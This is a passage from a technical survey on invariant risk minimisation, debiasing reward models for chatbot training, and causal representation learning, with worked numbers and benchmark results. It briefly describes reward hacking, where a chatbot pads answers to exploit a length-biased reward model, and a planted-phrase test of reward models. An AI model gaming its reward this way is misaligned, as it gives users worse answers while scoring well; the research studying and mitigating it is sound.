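*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves a more general version. If the total training error is at most δ, the penalty in each environment, which is the squared slope, is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope changes with the multiplier. With L = 1 and δ = 0.001, the penalty cannot exceed 0.002 in any environment. Similar environments create the same problem without memorisation, because a spurious feature that predicts well in all of them can also produce a low error. The failure comes partly from limited data and partly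 from the invariance principle itself, since more data would expose memorised labels but not a spurious feature that is equally reliable in every training environment.

Their fix squares the slope for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. It also exaggerates the differences between environments. One version, mm-IRMv1, gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty and can give the others negative weights. With penalties of 3 and 1 and a minimum weight of −1, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The other version, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties to their sum.

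The first change penalises the right predictor for unavoidable label noise. In the two-bit example with 10% label noise, the digit-only predictor has an average slope of zero, but its average squared slope is 0.23, so it still incurs the new penalty. That penalty is zero only for the constant zero predictor.

In simulations with five causal and five spurious variables, Yoshida and Slavakis measured the average squared error in the causal weights, whose true values were all 1. With noise levels of 0.2 and 1 in the two training environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced this error from 0.80 to 0.22. When the noise levels were closer together, at 0.2 and 0.6, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01. Setting every causal weight to zero would give an error of 1, so neither method recovered the causes in that case.

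They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with millions of parameters, on four image datasets. Average test accuracy was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for v-IRMv1 and 68.0% for mm-IRMv1. On Colored MNIST, the original penalty was near zero during the last 50 passes through the data, but v-IRMv1 had the higher test accuracy, 68.1% against 64.7%. On PACS, ordinary training (ERM) scored 76.7% and v-IRMv1 75.9%. The fix helps somewhat but doesn't make IRM reliably better than ERM.

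### What can be said for IRM

IRM works when its conditions hold. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three text datasets, each with spurious features produced in three ways: as an effect of the label, through a confounder and through selection. The language model, DistilBERT, was kept frozen, and only a linear head, which has little capacity to memorise, was trained. When the spurious correlation was reversed at test, IRM beat ERM in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it did worse than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

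These conditions were favourable because each setting had one designated spurious feature, and its agreement with the label differed clearly between two environments, for example 70% in one and 90% in the other. The classes were also balanced, which matters in the task where the label causes the text. The results are still good evidence that the principle can work beyond coloured digits, and that some failures in large networks come from how those networks are trained.

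More diverse environments solve the problem of the colour and patch count if they break the count's stable relation to the label, but they do not generally solve the two-bit problem. With α = 0.1, extra environments help IRMv1 only if the average β is roughly between 0.29 and 0.71, which makes colour a weak predictor overall. To rule out the switching predictor, the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible conditions, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would then do just as well.

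Kamath and colleagues give a more hopeful result for the original IRM. They assume that there are finitely many possible inputs and that their probabilities are an *analytic* function of the environment, meaning that the function's behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough to identify all the invariant predictors. Continuity alone is not enough, because a digit's label noise could stay constant throughout the training range and start to change just beyond it.

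Increasing the penalty weight λ reduces reliance on spurious features if λ was too small. It cannot rule out a predictor that relies on spurious features but already has zero penalty, and with finite data it can make the predictor output a constant.

Nonlinear classifiers can expose instability that the relaxation misses. In the two-bit example, a classifier free to remap each output separately would change 0.294 to 0.385 in one environment and to 0.500 in the other. Bae and colleagues try to come closer to the original invariance condition with *meta-IRM*, which adapts a copy of the whole network to one environment, measures the copy's error in another, and updates the original network to reduce these errors and the differences between them. On Colored MNIST, it reached 70.4% test accuracy, and 68.3% with half the data.

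With both colour and patch, however, meta-IRM scored only 54.5% when the correlations were reversed and 58.1% when each feature matched the label 90% of the time. Bae and colleagues count this as success because the accuracy changes little, but a predictor using only the digit could reach 75%. Solving the original IRM problem better cannot explain this result either, because the exact solution uses the colour and patch count and would score 14.5% on the reversed data.

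### Symptoms and checks

| Failure | Where the fault lies | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious features combine into a stable one | Principle | Zero penalty, but accuracy collapses when the features shift together | Hold out an environment with a different combination of conditions |
| Predictor switches on unfamiliar inputs | Principle | Good results near the training data and a sudden drop far from them | Test on increasingly distant environments |
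| Overconfident and underconfident outputs cancel | Relaxation | Zero penalty, but the same output means different things in different environments | Compare the average label at each output value |
| Error and penalty conflict | Optimisation | Results change sharply with λ or the timing of the penalty | Repeat training with several settings and random seeds |
| Sampling error rules out the causal feature | Sample | Outputs become nearly constant as λ grows | Plot the spread of outputs against λ |
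| Network memorises its labels | Sample | Penalty is near zero in training but larger on new examples | Compute the penalty on held-out data from the same environments |

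## Splitting a representation into a causal part and a spurious part

IRM is designed to keep spurious features out of the representation. Another family of methods lets the network learn both kinds of feature but gives each kind its own part of the representation, so that the final prediction can use only the causal part. Getting each feature into the right part is difficult.

Much of the recent work on this concerns reward models, which learn to score chatbot answers from people's choices between pairs. If r(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, the usual training loss is

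−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score well. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may score longer answers higher, and the chatbot learns to pad its answers without improving them, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Spurious features do more harm here than in an ordinary classifier because training the chatbot in effect searches for answers that exploit them.

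### Separate heads for quality and length

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two heads that read the same features. The quality head produces a score r_Q, the length head produces a score r_L, and their sum has to predict people's choices. The training loss has three terms:

- *Ranking*: −log σ( [r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w)] − [r_Q(y_l) + r_L(y_l)] ). This is the usual loss, applied to the sum of the two scores.
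- *Correlation*: |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the ordinary correlation across a batch of answers and length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The minimum is −1, when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L correlates with it perfectly.
- *Orthogonality*: |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. This is zero when the heads read perpendicular directions in the space of features.

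A quality head with all its weights at zero would do well on the last two terms, so the method also normalises the weights of both heads. After training, the developers discard the length head and train the chatbot on r_Q alone.

The token count ties each head to its role. The orthogonality term alone could not do this. If two features correlate at 0.4 and each head uses only one of them, the heads' weights are orthogonal but their scores still correlate at 0.4.

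The reward models in *ODIN* learned from 22,065 comparisons in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary reward model | Two heads, no orthogonality term | Two heads, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Pairs where people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Pairs where people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

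One rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell by about one point. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated chatbots trained on the quality head above those trained on ordinary reward models whenever answers averaged at least 210 tokens. The comparison was between chatbots with similar answer lengths, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The chatbots trained on the quality head still did better when the ordinary reward models were combined with other safeguards, such as a direct penalty on length. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the chatbots trained on the quality head.

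### Zero correlation is not zero dependence

A score that is uncorrelated with length can still depend on it. Suppose that true quality Q and length L both have mean 0 and variance 1, and that they correlate at 0.4 because careful answers tend to be longer. For a score S = Q + wL, the covariance with length is

Cov(S, L) = Cov(Q, L) + w·Var(L) = 0.4 + w.

The score Q + wL is uncorrelated with length L only if w = −0.4. The resulting score, Q − 0.4L, penalises good answers for being long. An answer two standard deviations longer than another must be more than 0.8 standard deviations better to score higher. True quality, which has w = 0, would fail the correlation test because it is correlated with length.

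The ranking loss does not correct this, because it applies to the sum of the two heads. If r_Q = Q − 0.4L and r_L = 0.4L, the sum is Q and ranks every pair correctly, while the correlation term reaches its minimum of −1. The penalty on long answers takes effect only when the developers discard the length head.

Fokoué simulates a similar situation, in which a hidden variable raises both quality and length but length has no effect on preference. The reward model sees only a noisy measure of quality. Ordinary training gives length a positive weight, because length is a clue to the quality that the noisy measure misses. Each token a chatbot adds would then raise its reward by that weight. Statistically adjusting for length brings the weight on length close to zero, which is correct here. A score with zero weight on length would still correlate with length, because better answers tend to be longer.

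Correlation can also miss curved relationships. If length L is distributed symmetrically around a mean of 0, a score equal to L² has zero Pearson and rank correlation with L, even though L determines the score.

The accuracies in the table suggest that the quality head still favoured length. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, and we can calculate that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of them, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation may not show this preference because it covers answers to many prompts, while each choice is between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose that answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one prompt score 1 and 2, and that answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another score 0.5 and 1.5. The longer answer scores higher for both prompts, but the correlation between length and score across all four answers is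 zero.

### Knowing only where the spurious feature is

The two-head design works on one feature that has been named and can be measured. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that score answers to questions about images, and it assumes only that the spurious features are in the text.

One method trains a second reward model on the same pairs without the images, and uses its errors to weight the main model's training examples. Each example's weight is L_t / (L + L_t), where L is the main model's loss on the example and L_t is the text-only model's loss. With L = 0.5, an example that the text-only model gets badly wrong (L_t = 2) has a weight of 0.8, and one that it predicts well (L_t = 0.1) has a weight of 0.17. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the text is not enough. Like the length head, the text-only model is needed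 only during training.

Average accuracy on datasets not used for training rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on new examples from the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The weighting can also reduce the influence of valid evidence in the text, such as an answer that contradicts itself.

Li and colleagues also show why removing length is not enough. On one dataset, a model that never saw the images reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model. It remained highly accurate after they balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The dataset's creators had produced the rejected answers by inserting errors into good ones, and the model could identify the rejected answers from the inserted details.

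### Splitting without naming the spurious feature

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without any description of the spurious features. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the vector h that a language model computes from a prompt and an answer. An encoder turns h into two random vectors, z_c for causal features and z_n for everything else. Training combines five terms:

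L_pref + a·B_c + b·L_rec + c·B_n − d·L_adv

- L_pref is the usual ranking loss, for a reward head that reads only z_c.
- B_c and B_n are *bottlenecks*. They measure how far the distributions of z_c and z_n depart from pure noise, so storing information in either vector has a cost.
- L_rec is the error of a decoder that reconstructs h from both vectors together. It discourages the encoder from discarding information.
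- L_adv is the ranking loss of an *adversary*, a second head that tries to predict people's choices from z_n.

The adversary minimises L_adv, while the encoder, reward head and decoder minimise the whole expression, in which L_adv has a minus sign. To train the encoder and the adversary at once, Yang and colleagues use *gradient reversal*, a technique from the domain-adversarial training described earlier. A layer between z_n and the adversary passes values forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder's weights change to worsen the adversary's predictions while the adversary's own weights change to improve them.

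The main baselines are an ordinary reward model, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM trains the features by contrasting good and bad answers, and InfoRM has a bottleneck but does not split the representation.

| Measure | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer, new maths datasets | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Choosing the better answer, new dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
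| Maths problems solved by the trained chatbot, new datasets | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
| Choosing the better answer, dialogue with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 62.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

The chatbot trained with InfoRM scored misleadingly low because it often left out the box required for its final answer. GoalRM is a fairer comparison, and CausalRM leads it by about one point. In dialogue, another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers. On new datasets, it rated CausalRM's chatbot better in 31.6% of cases and GoalRM's better in 17.8%, with ties in the rest.

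Yang and colleagues also grouped maths answers by length and compared the average reward of each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for the two-head method from *ODIN*, which uses length information in training. They used only the chosen answers, which in the maths data are the correct ones, so the average reward should be nearly constant across groups. Using only correct answers avoids the problem with the correlation test, where true quality varied with length.

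### Where a predictive spurious feature ends up

These results are good, but the training terms do not explain them. If a spurious feature predicts people's choices in the training data, the ranking loss is lower when z_c contains the feature, and the adversarial term is lower when z_n does not. The reconstruction term is lower when at least one of them contains it. Together, the three terms therefore favour storing the feature in z_c, the part meant for causal features.

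The adversary also cannot directly make the reward less dependent on spurious features, because z_n is not an input to the reward head. It can, however, discourage the encoder from leaving useful features in z_n.

Only the bottleneck on z_c discourages storing a predictive spurious feature there, and it penalizes information regardless of its source. It can remove features that predict little or repeat what other features provide, but it cannot be relied on to remove strongly predictive ones. In Colored MNIST's pooled training data, colour provides 0.39 bits of information about the label and the digit's class provides 0.19, while each takes one bit to store. A bottleneck with room for only one would therefore keep colour.

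The argument from Lin and colleagues also applies to CausalRM, which uses one pooled dataset. That dataset would be the same for Colored MNIST as for MCOLOR, where colour is the causal feature, so CausalRM would have no basis for splitting the representation differently in the two cases.

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable up to an invertible transformation. Their theorem assumes that there are several environments that differ enough in their spurious features, and that the learned z_c has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training loss does not use environments or enforce this condition on z_c, so the theorem does not cover the method they tested.

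Their experiment with a planted phrase directly tests this reasoning. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. Picking the answer that contains the phrase, and guessing when both or neither contain it, gives the right choice in 80% of training pairs. Ordinary reward models reach only about 71% on new pairs from the unaltered data, so the phrase is a very useful feature to store in z_c during training.

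At test time, they added the phrase to chosen and rejected answers at the same rate, 30%. CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after training on unaltered data, while the ordinary model's was 11.4 points lower. If they added the phrase to each answer independently, it would distinguish the answers in 42% of test pairs. A model that always followed it in those pairs, and otherwise did as well as CausalRM does on unaltered data, would score about 63%. CausalRM's 70.6% is well above that, so it probably did learn to rely less on the phrase. (If they always added the phrase to both answers together, the test would be much weaker, because the phrase could not favour either one.)

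This is hard to attribute to the bottleneck on z_c. Removing that bottleneck lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on the planted-phrase test, although it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on new datasets. Removing the bottleneck on z_n lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 24.6. Removing the split lowered it by 3.8 points, but the figures for that version are identical to InfoRM's, and InfoRM used a bottleneck weight of 0.1 instead of 0.001. Some of the difference may therefore come from the weight rather than the split.

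Yang and colleagues separately tested whether the reward responds to the causal feature by changing only the final answer in maths solutions, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. CausalRM's reward moved in the correct direction in 86.1% and 86.6% of cases, compared with 65.0% and 63.7% for the ordinary model. Testing both directions was a good choice because each edit makes the final answer disagree with the working above it, so a model that merely detected inconsistency would lower its reward in both cases. The test shows that the reward depends on the final answer, but not that it ignores everything else.

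### Masks and swapped parts

*Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMIB, a method that divides a representation with a mask. CaMIB detects sentiment, humour or sarcasm from inputs such as a speaker's words, voice and facial expressions. It combines these inputs into one set of features, and a small network gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1. The causal part of a feature is m times its value, and the shortcut part is (1 − m) times its value. If m is 0.9, a feature with value 2 is split into 1.8 for the causal part and 0.2 for the shortcut part.

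A mask alone does not remove information, since a later layer could multiply 0.2 by 10 and recover the original feature. The method therefore adds further training terms:

- The causal part must predict the label.
- Predictions from the shortcut part must be uninformative, for example equal probabilities for every class.
- The causal part of one example, added to the shortcut part of another, must still predict the first example's label.
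- The causal part must stay close to a summary of the inputs that a self-attention layer computes.

The swap in the third term trains the classifier to ignore the shortcut part, but it does not put spurious features in that part. Suppose most sarcastic clips in the training data have a studio background. If the background is in the causal part, it stays with the right label after every swap and helps the prediction. Moving it to the shortcut part would make it useless after a swap and increase the loss. The second term also pushes the background out of the shortcut part, because the background predicts the label. Recombining graphs, as described earlier, fails for much the same reason when the model has confused the two parts.

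Jiang and colleagues call the attention summary in the fourth term an *instrumental variable*. In statistics, this is a variable that influences a cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, an economist might use a random lottery for school places to study the effect of schooling. The attention summary has no such outside source of randomness, because the network computes it from the same inputs, so it can contain the same spurious features. Jiang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training strengthens attention to features that reduce the loss. However, a predictive spurious feature also reduces the loss, so training can strengthen attention to it too.

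On a standard sentiment dataset, CaMIB separated negative from non-negative clips with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for ITHP, which has a bottleneck but no causal split. On a version of the dataset with a deliberately shifted test set, the scores were 82.8% and 79.5%, so CaMIB's lead grew from 2.1 to 3.3 points. Removing the attention summary caused one of the largest drops in performance, and removing the term that makes the shortcut part uninformative caused the smallest. The improvement may therefore come more from better use of context across words, voice and face than from the separation itself.

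### Edited training pairs

Srivastava and colleagues supply the missing information by changing the training data. Once a language model has named the causal attributes of a good answer, their method, Crome, builds new pairs in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one causal attribute, such as factual accuracy, while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer.
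2. The method attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
3. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The minimum is 0.69, at Δ = 0, and a difference of 2 raises it to 1.13. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.)

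The edits provide a direct signal that a particular attribute matters, which CausalRM's training loss lacks. But an edit can change spurious attributes too. If the clearer version of an answer is also longer, the model could learn to reward length. The ties are meant to prevent this. When both versions answer a different question from the one asked, neither is useful, so the model should not prefer the longer one.

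The ties do not fully prevent a network from rewarding spurious features such as length, because it can detect whether an answer is relevant to its question. It could learn to reward length in relevant answers and give all irrelevant answers the same score, which would satisfy every tie. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between answers to the original question. In one version, the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. This addresses the problem more directly, but the rewriting was imperfect, and they warn that even a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality.

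The theoretical result covers an ideal case in which every attribute is either present or absent, each edit changes exactly one causal attribute, and the true reward is a simple function of those attributes. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so a model could cope with very many of them. The proof also assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. This excludes one of the main cases the ties were designed for, where making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

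The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8% with Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a design that compares two answers directly. Most of the gain was in safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%). When a weaker language model wrote the edits, accuracy was still 85.2%, so the gain does not depend entirely on having a strong model write them.

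A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the wording or format of the test items without changing their meaning. Crome beat RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. But Crome was still sensitive to these alterations. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower in relative terms than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. All the versions with ties did better than training on the edited pairs alone. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best score on RewardBench, and the rewritten rejected answers gave the best score on reWordBench.

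### Using the prompt as a guide

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of causal attributes with the assumption that an answer combines the intention behind the prompt with spurious features that are independent of the prompt, such as wordiness. A decoder learns to reconstruct the prompt's internal representation from an answer. Features that vary at random between answers to the same prompt don't help with this reconstruction, so in theory the decoder learns to ignore them. The reconstruction error then serves as an additional signal when training the reward model.

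The decoder scored the original answer as a better match for the prompt than a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but its accuracy was close to 50% at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder adds information independent of people's preferences. It also means that the signal alone is almost useless for judging which of two real answers is better. Adding the signal to reward-model training still raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

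The assumption fails in some ordinary cases. Requests for essays get longer answers than requests for dates, so length depends on the prompt. Safety causes a different problem, because a good refusal can look off-topic while a harmful answer follows the prompt closely. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with people's choices.

### What each design needs in advance

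| Design | What someone has to supply or assume | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and length heads (*ODIN*) | The spurious feature and its value for every answer | Other spurious features stay in the quality head, and long good answers may lose points |
| Text-only second model (Li and colleagues) | Which input contains the spurious features | Spurious features in the image remain, and valid evidence in the text loses weight |
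| Two parts with an adversary (Yang and colleagues) | That spurious features predict too little to be worth storing | Strong spurious features enter the causal part |
| Masks and swaps (Jiang and colleagues) | That the attention summary follows causal features | Strong spurious features enter the causal part |
| Edited pairs (Srivastava and colleagues) | A list of causal attributes and a model that can edit them separately | Edits change other attributes too |
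| Prompt reconstruction (Lu and colleagues) | That spurious features are independent of the prompt | Prompt-dependent features remain, and refusals look off-topic |

Every design needs some information or assumption beyond the training data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind for unlabelled data in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each of its parts responds to only one of the factors that generated the data. Locatello and colleagues showed that if there are at least two independent factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same.

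Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each have a standard normal distribution. Define u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent standard normal variables, but changing z₁ changes both of them. Any process that generates images from z₁ and z₂ has an equivalent that generates the same images from u₁ and u₂. The images alone therefore don't determine which pair is the real one, so a method that uses only the images needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

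Reward models have people's choices as labels, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. These labels help to separate features that predict preference from features that do not, but they cannot show which predictors are causal and which are spurious. For this reason, *ODIN* cites the theorem as a reason to supervise every head except one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without ground-truth labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion.

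## Recovering hidden causal variables, and tests where the answer is known

The methods in the previous sections try to keep some features and drop others. *Causal representation learning* has a more ambitious goal: to recover the hidden variables that generated the data and, in many cases, the causal graph that links them. For chest X-rays, a successful method might learn one variable for the size of a collapsed lung and another for the chest drain, with an arrow from the first to the second. A person could then decide which of these variables a diagnostic model may use.

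Locatello and colleagues' theorem rules out recovering hidden causal variables from unlabelled images alone, so every method needs extra data or assumptions. Researchers have proved many theorems about which data and assumptions are enough in principle, and a few teams have built systems with known variables to test whether the methods work in practice.

### The mixing function and what counts as recovery

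The theory assumes that a structural equation model first gives values to the hidden variables z. A *mixing function* f then turns these values into an observation x = f(z), such as an image with far more pixels than there are hidden variables. Most theorems require f to be smooth and *injective* (different hidden values always produce different observations). If one object in an image completely covers another, f is not injective, and no method can recover the covered object's position from the image.

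An encoder is meant to undo f, but it can't recover everything. An image doesn't show which hidden variable should come first, or whether an angle should be in degrees or radians. The strongest theorems therefore guarantee *identifiability up to order and scale*, which means that with unlimited data, each learned variable equals one true variable multiplied by a constant. Weaker theorems allow more ambiguity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electrical circuit whose hidden variables are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

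| Ambiguity that remains | A learned representation that still counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Order and scale | (3V, −R, 2T, 0.5I) |
| Order and any invertible change to each variable | (R³, tanh T, sinh V, ∛I) |
| Linear mixing | Four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V |
| Mixing within blocks | Two variables that jointly encode T and I, and two that jointly encode R and V |

The weakest guarantee may be enough for prediction. If all the causal features are in one block and all the spurious ones in another, mixing within the blocks does no harm. But if a block contains both kinds, you can't drop the spurious features without losing some causal ones.

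Causal links between the hidden variables create another ambiguity. Suppose that s₁ causes s₂ through the equation s₂ = h(s₁) + n, where n is independent noise. An encoder could output s₁ and s₂ − h(s₁), which is just n. These two outputs are independent, with no causal link between them, but they contain all the information in the originals, so a suitable decoder would produce exactly the same images from them. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to show that ordinary observations cannot identify the variables when the mixing function is unrestricted.

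### What interventions, views and time series provide

Suppose room temperature affects a resistor's resistance, which affects the current, so the graph is T → R → I. An *intervention on a single variable* could set the resistance at random, regardless of temperature. This changes the distributions of R and I but not of T. An encoder that compares data with and without the intervention can search for a feature whose distribution stays the same. An intervention on the current changes only the distribution of I, so it distinguishes I from T and R but doesn't distinguish T from R.

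*Several views* of one scene allow a more direct comparison. If a camera and a thermometer record the same circuit at the same moment, the temperature is the same in both records. Two encoders trained to agree on such pairs of records should keep what the views share and discard the rest.

In a time series, an action may change one variable while each of the others follows its usual dynamics, so that the distribution of its next value given the previous state stays the same. Existing theorems that use this generally assume that hidden variables don't affect each other within a single time step.

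Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove that 30 published identifiability results are special cases of one theorem. In every case, some property of the variables to be recovered stays the same across parts of the data:

| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Intervention on a single variable | The distribution of variables that it does not affect |
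| Several views | The exact values of the shared variables |
| Time series with interventions | How undisturbed variables depend on the previous state |
| Several prediction tasks on the same inputs | The variables that the tasks have in common |
| Labelled environments | The error of the best predictor |

The last row covers methods such as IRM, although it fits V-REx better, because IRM allows the error to differ between environments.

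Under the theorem, the chosen part of the representation identifies the variables in question as a block if it keeps the invariant property and retains all the information about those variables. Someone must know in advance which datasets share the property, and the property must fail whenever any other variable enters the representation.

That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose an intervention moves a normally distributed variable z from mean 0 to mean 1 and leaves its variance at 1. The feature (z − ½)² then has the same distribution before and after, so it looks unaffected although z has changed. Its distribution would differ in a third dataset where z has mean 3, so the problem is again too few environments.

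Yao and colleagues also show that the change need not be a real intervention. In a simulated chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, they replaced z₂ with unrelated random values while z₃ continued to respond to the old ones. No physical action could do this, because z₃ would respond to the new values. The method still recovered z₁ and z₃, whose distributions stayed the same, with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87 (1 is perfect), but z₂ scored only 0.07. Finding the variables therefore requires only that something stays the same, while finding the graph between them usually requires causal assumptions as well.

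Variables outside the unchanged block are generally not identifiable, as the low score for z₂ illustrates. Yao and colleagues give an exception for variables that are independent of the unchanged ones, provided the encoder preserves all the information in the input. Spurious features usually correlate with causal ones, so this exception will rarely help to recover them.

Their test on real data used partly labelled videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affected grooming. ERM's estimate had a bias about as large as the true effect, and adding the V-REx penalty reduced the bias to about 20% of the effect. Labels for the whole trial made it possible to measure this bias, but nobody knows the hidden variables behind the videos. The result therefore supports the penalty as a practical tool but doesn't show which variables the network found.

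### Which assumptions newer theorems relax

Early theorems typically assumed that each intervention changes one variable, that it cuts the variable off from its causes, or that researchers know which interventions share a target. Such assumptions rarely hold for real changes. For example, a new hospital scanner may alter contrast, resolution and framing at once.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops all three assumptions. An environment may change any number of unknown variables, and it may weaken or alter their dependence on their causes without removing it. The mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. The theorem shows that the whole graph can be recovered, and that each learned variable depends only on the matching true variable and, in some cases, some of its direct causes. In the chain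 T → R → I, T and R can be recovered separately, but the learned version of I may also contain R.

These gains require other assumptions. The hidden variables must have Gaussian noise, their relations cannot be linear in every environment, and the mixing function must be the same in all of them. The theorem also requires many environments whose differences are mathematically independent. By the paper's formula, a chain of three variables requires at least 14 environments, and a chain of ten requires 56. Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulations with three hidden variables and left real data to future work.

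Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduce the number of environments instead. They also allow interventions on several unknown variables at once, but each intervention must hold its targets fixed, and both the mixing function and the causal relations must be linear. The method works as follows:

1. A variable held fixed adds no variation to the observations. In each environment, the data therefore vary only in directions that belong to the remaining variables.
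2. Counting how many directions different environments have in common reveals which variables each intervention fixed.
3. To find one variable's direction, take all the environments in which it was free to vary. Its own direction is the only one they share.
4. Once the directions are known, two ordinary datasets with different noise levels reveal the graph.

For step 3 to work, every pair of variables needs one environment that fixes the first but not the second, and another that fixes the second but not the first. Six interventions can do this for 20 variables if each variable is fixed in a different set of three. Fixing one variable at a time would take about 20 interventions. When each intervention can fix several variables, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, which is the best possible rate.

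Lee and colleagues also prove how fast the errors shrink with more data. Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and give no such rate. But their result would not apply directly to photographs, whose pixels are not a linear function of the objects in them.

### Three scores for systems with known variables

When the true variables are known, researchers commonly use three scores.

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between learned and true variables, under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average largest. Suppose the first learned variable has correlations of 0.2 with temperature and −0.9 with current, and the second has correlations of 0.8 with temperature and 0.3 with current. The best pairing matches the first with current and the second with temperature, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The order, sign and scale of the learned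 variables do not affect it.

The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) counts the differences between the learned graph and the true one. If the true graph is T → R → I and a method finds only T → R, the distance is 1. If it finds T → R and I → R, the distance is 2 under the usual convention in this field, because the reversed arrow counts as one missing arrow and one false arrow.

*R-squared* (R²) is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression can predict from the learned variables. If the variance is 4 and the prediction errors have variance 1, R² is 0.75. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

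A high R² shows that the learned variables contain the information in the true ones, but each learned variable may still mix several true ones. In the last section's example, the learned variables were (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A linear regression recovers both true variables perfectly from these, so R² is 1. Each learned variable has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with either true one, so the MCC is 0.71.

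MCC can also mislead, especially when the true variables are correlated. If the learned variables are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, the MCC is 0.89 when z₁ and z₂ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, though the mixing is the same. Joshi and colleagues found other failures in controlled tests. MCC stayed at 1.0 when a representation dropped nine of ten true variables, because it scored only the matched pair. It reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many learned variables as samples, since some noise variable usually correlates with each true one by chance. R² stayed near zero for noise, so reporting both scores is useful, along with the result for a random representation.

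### A physical test in a light tunnel

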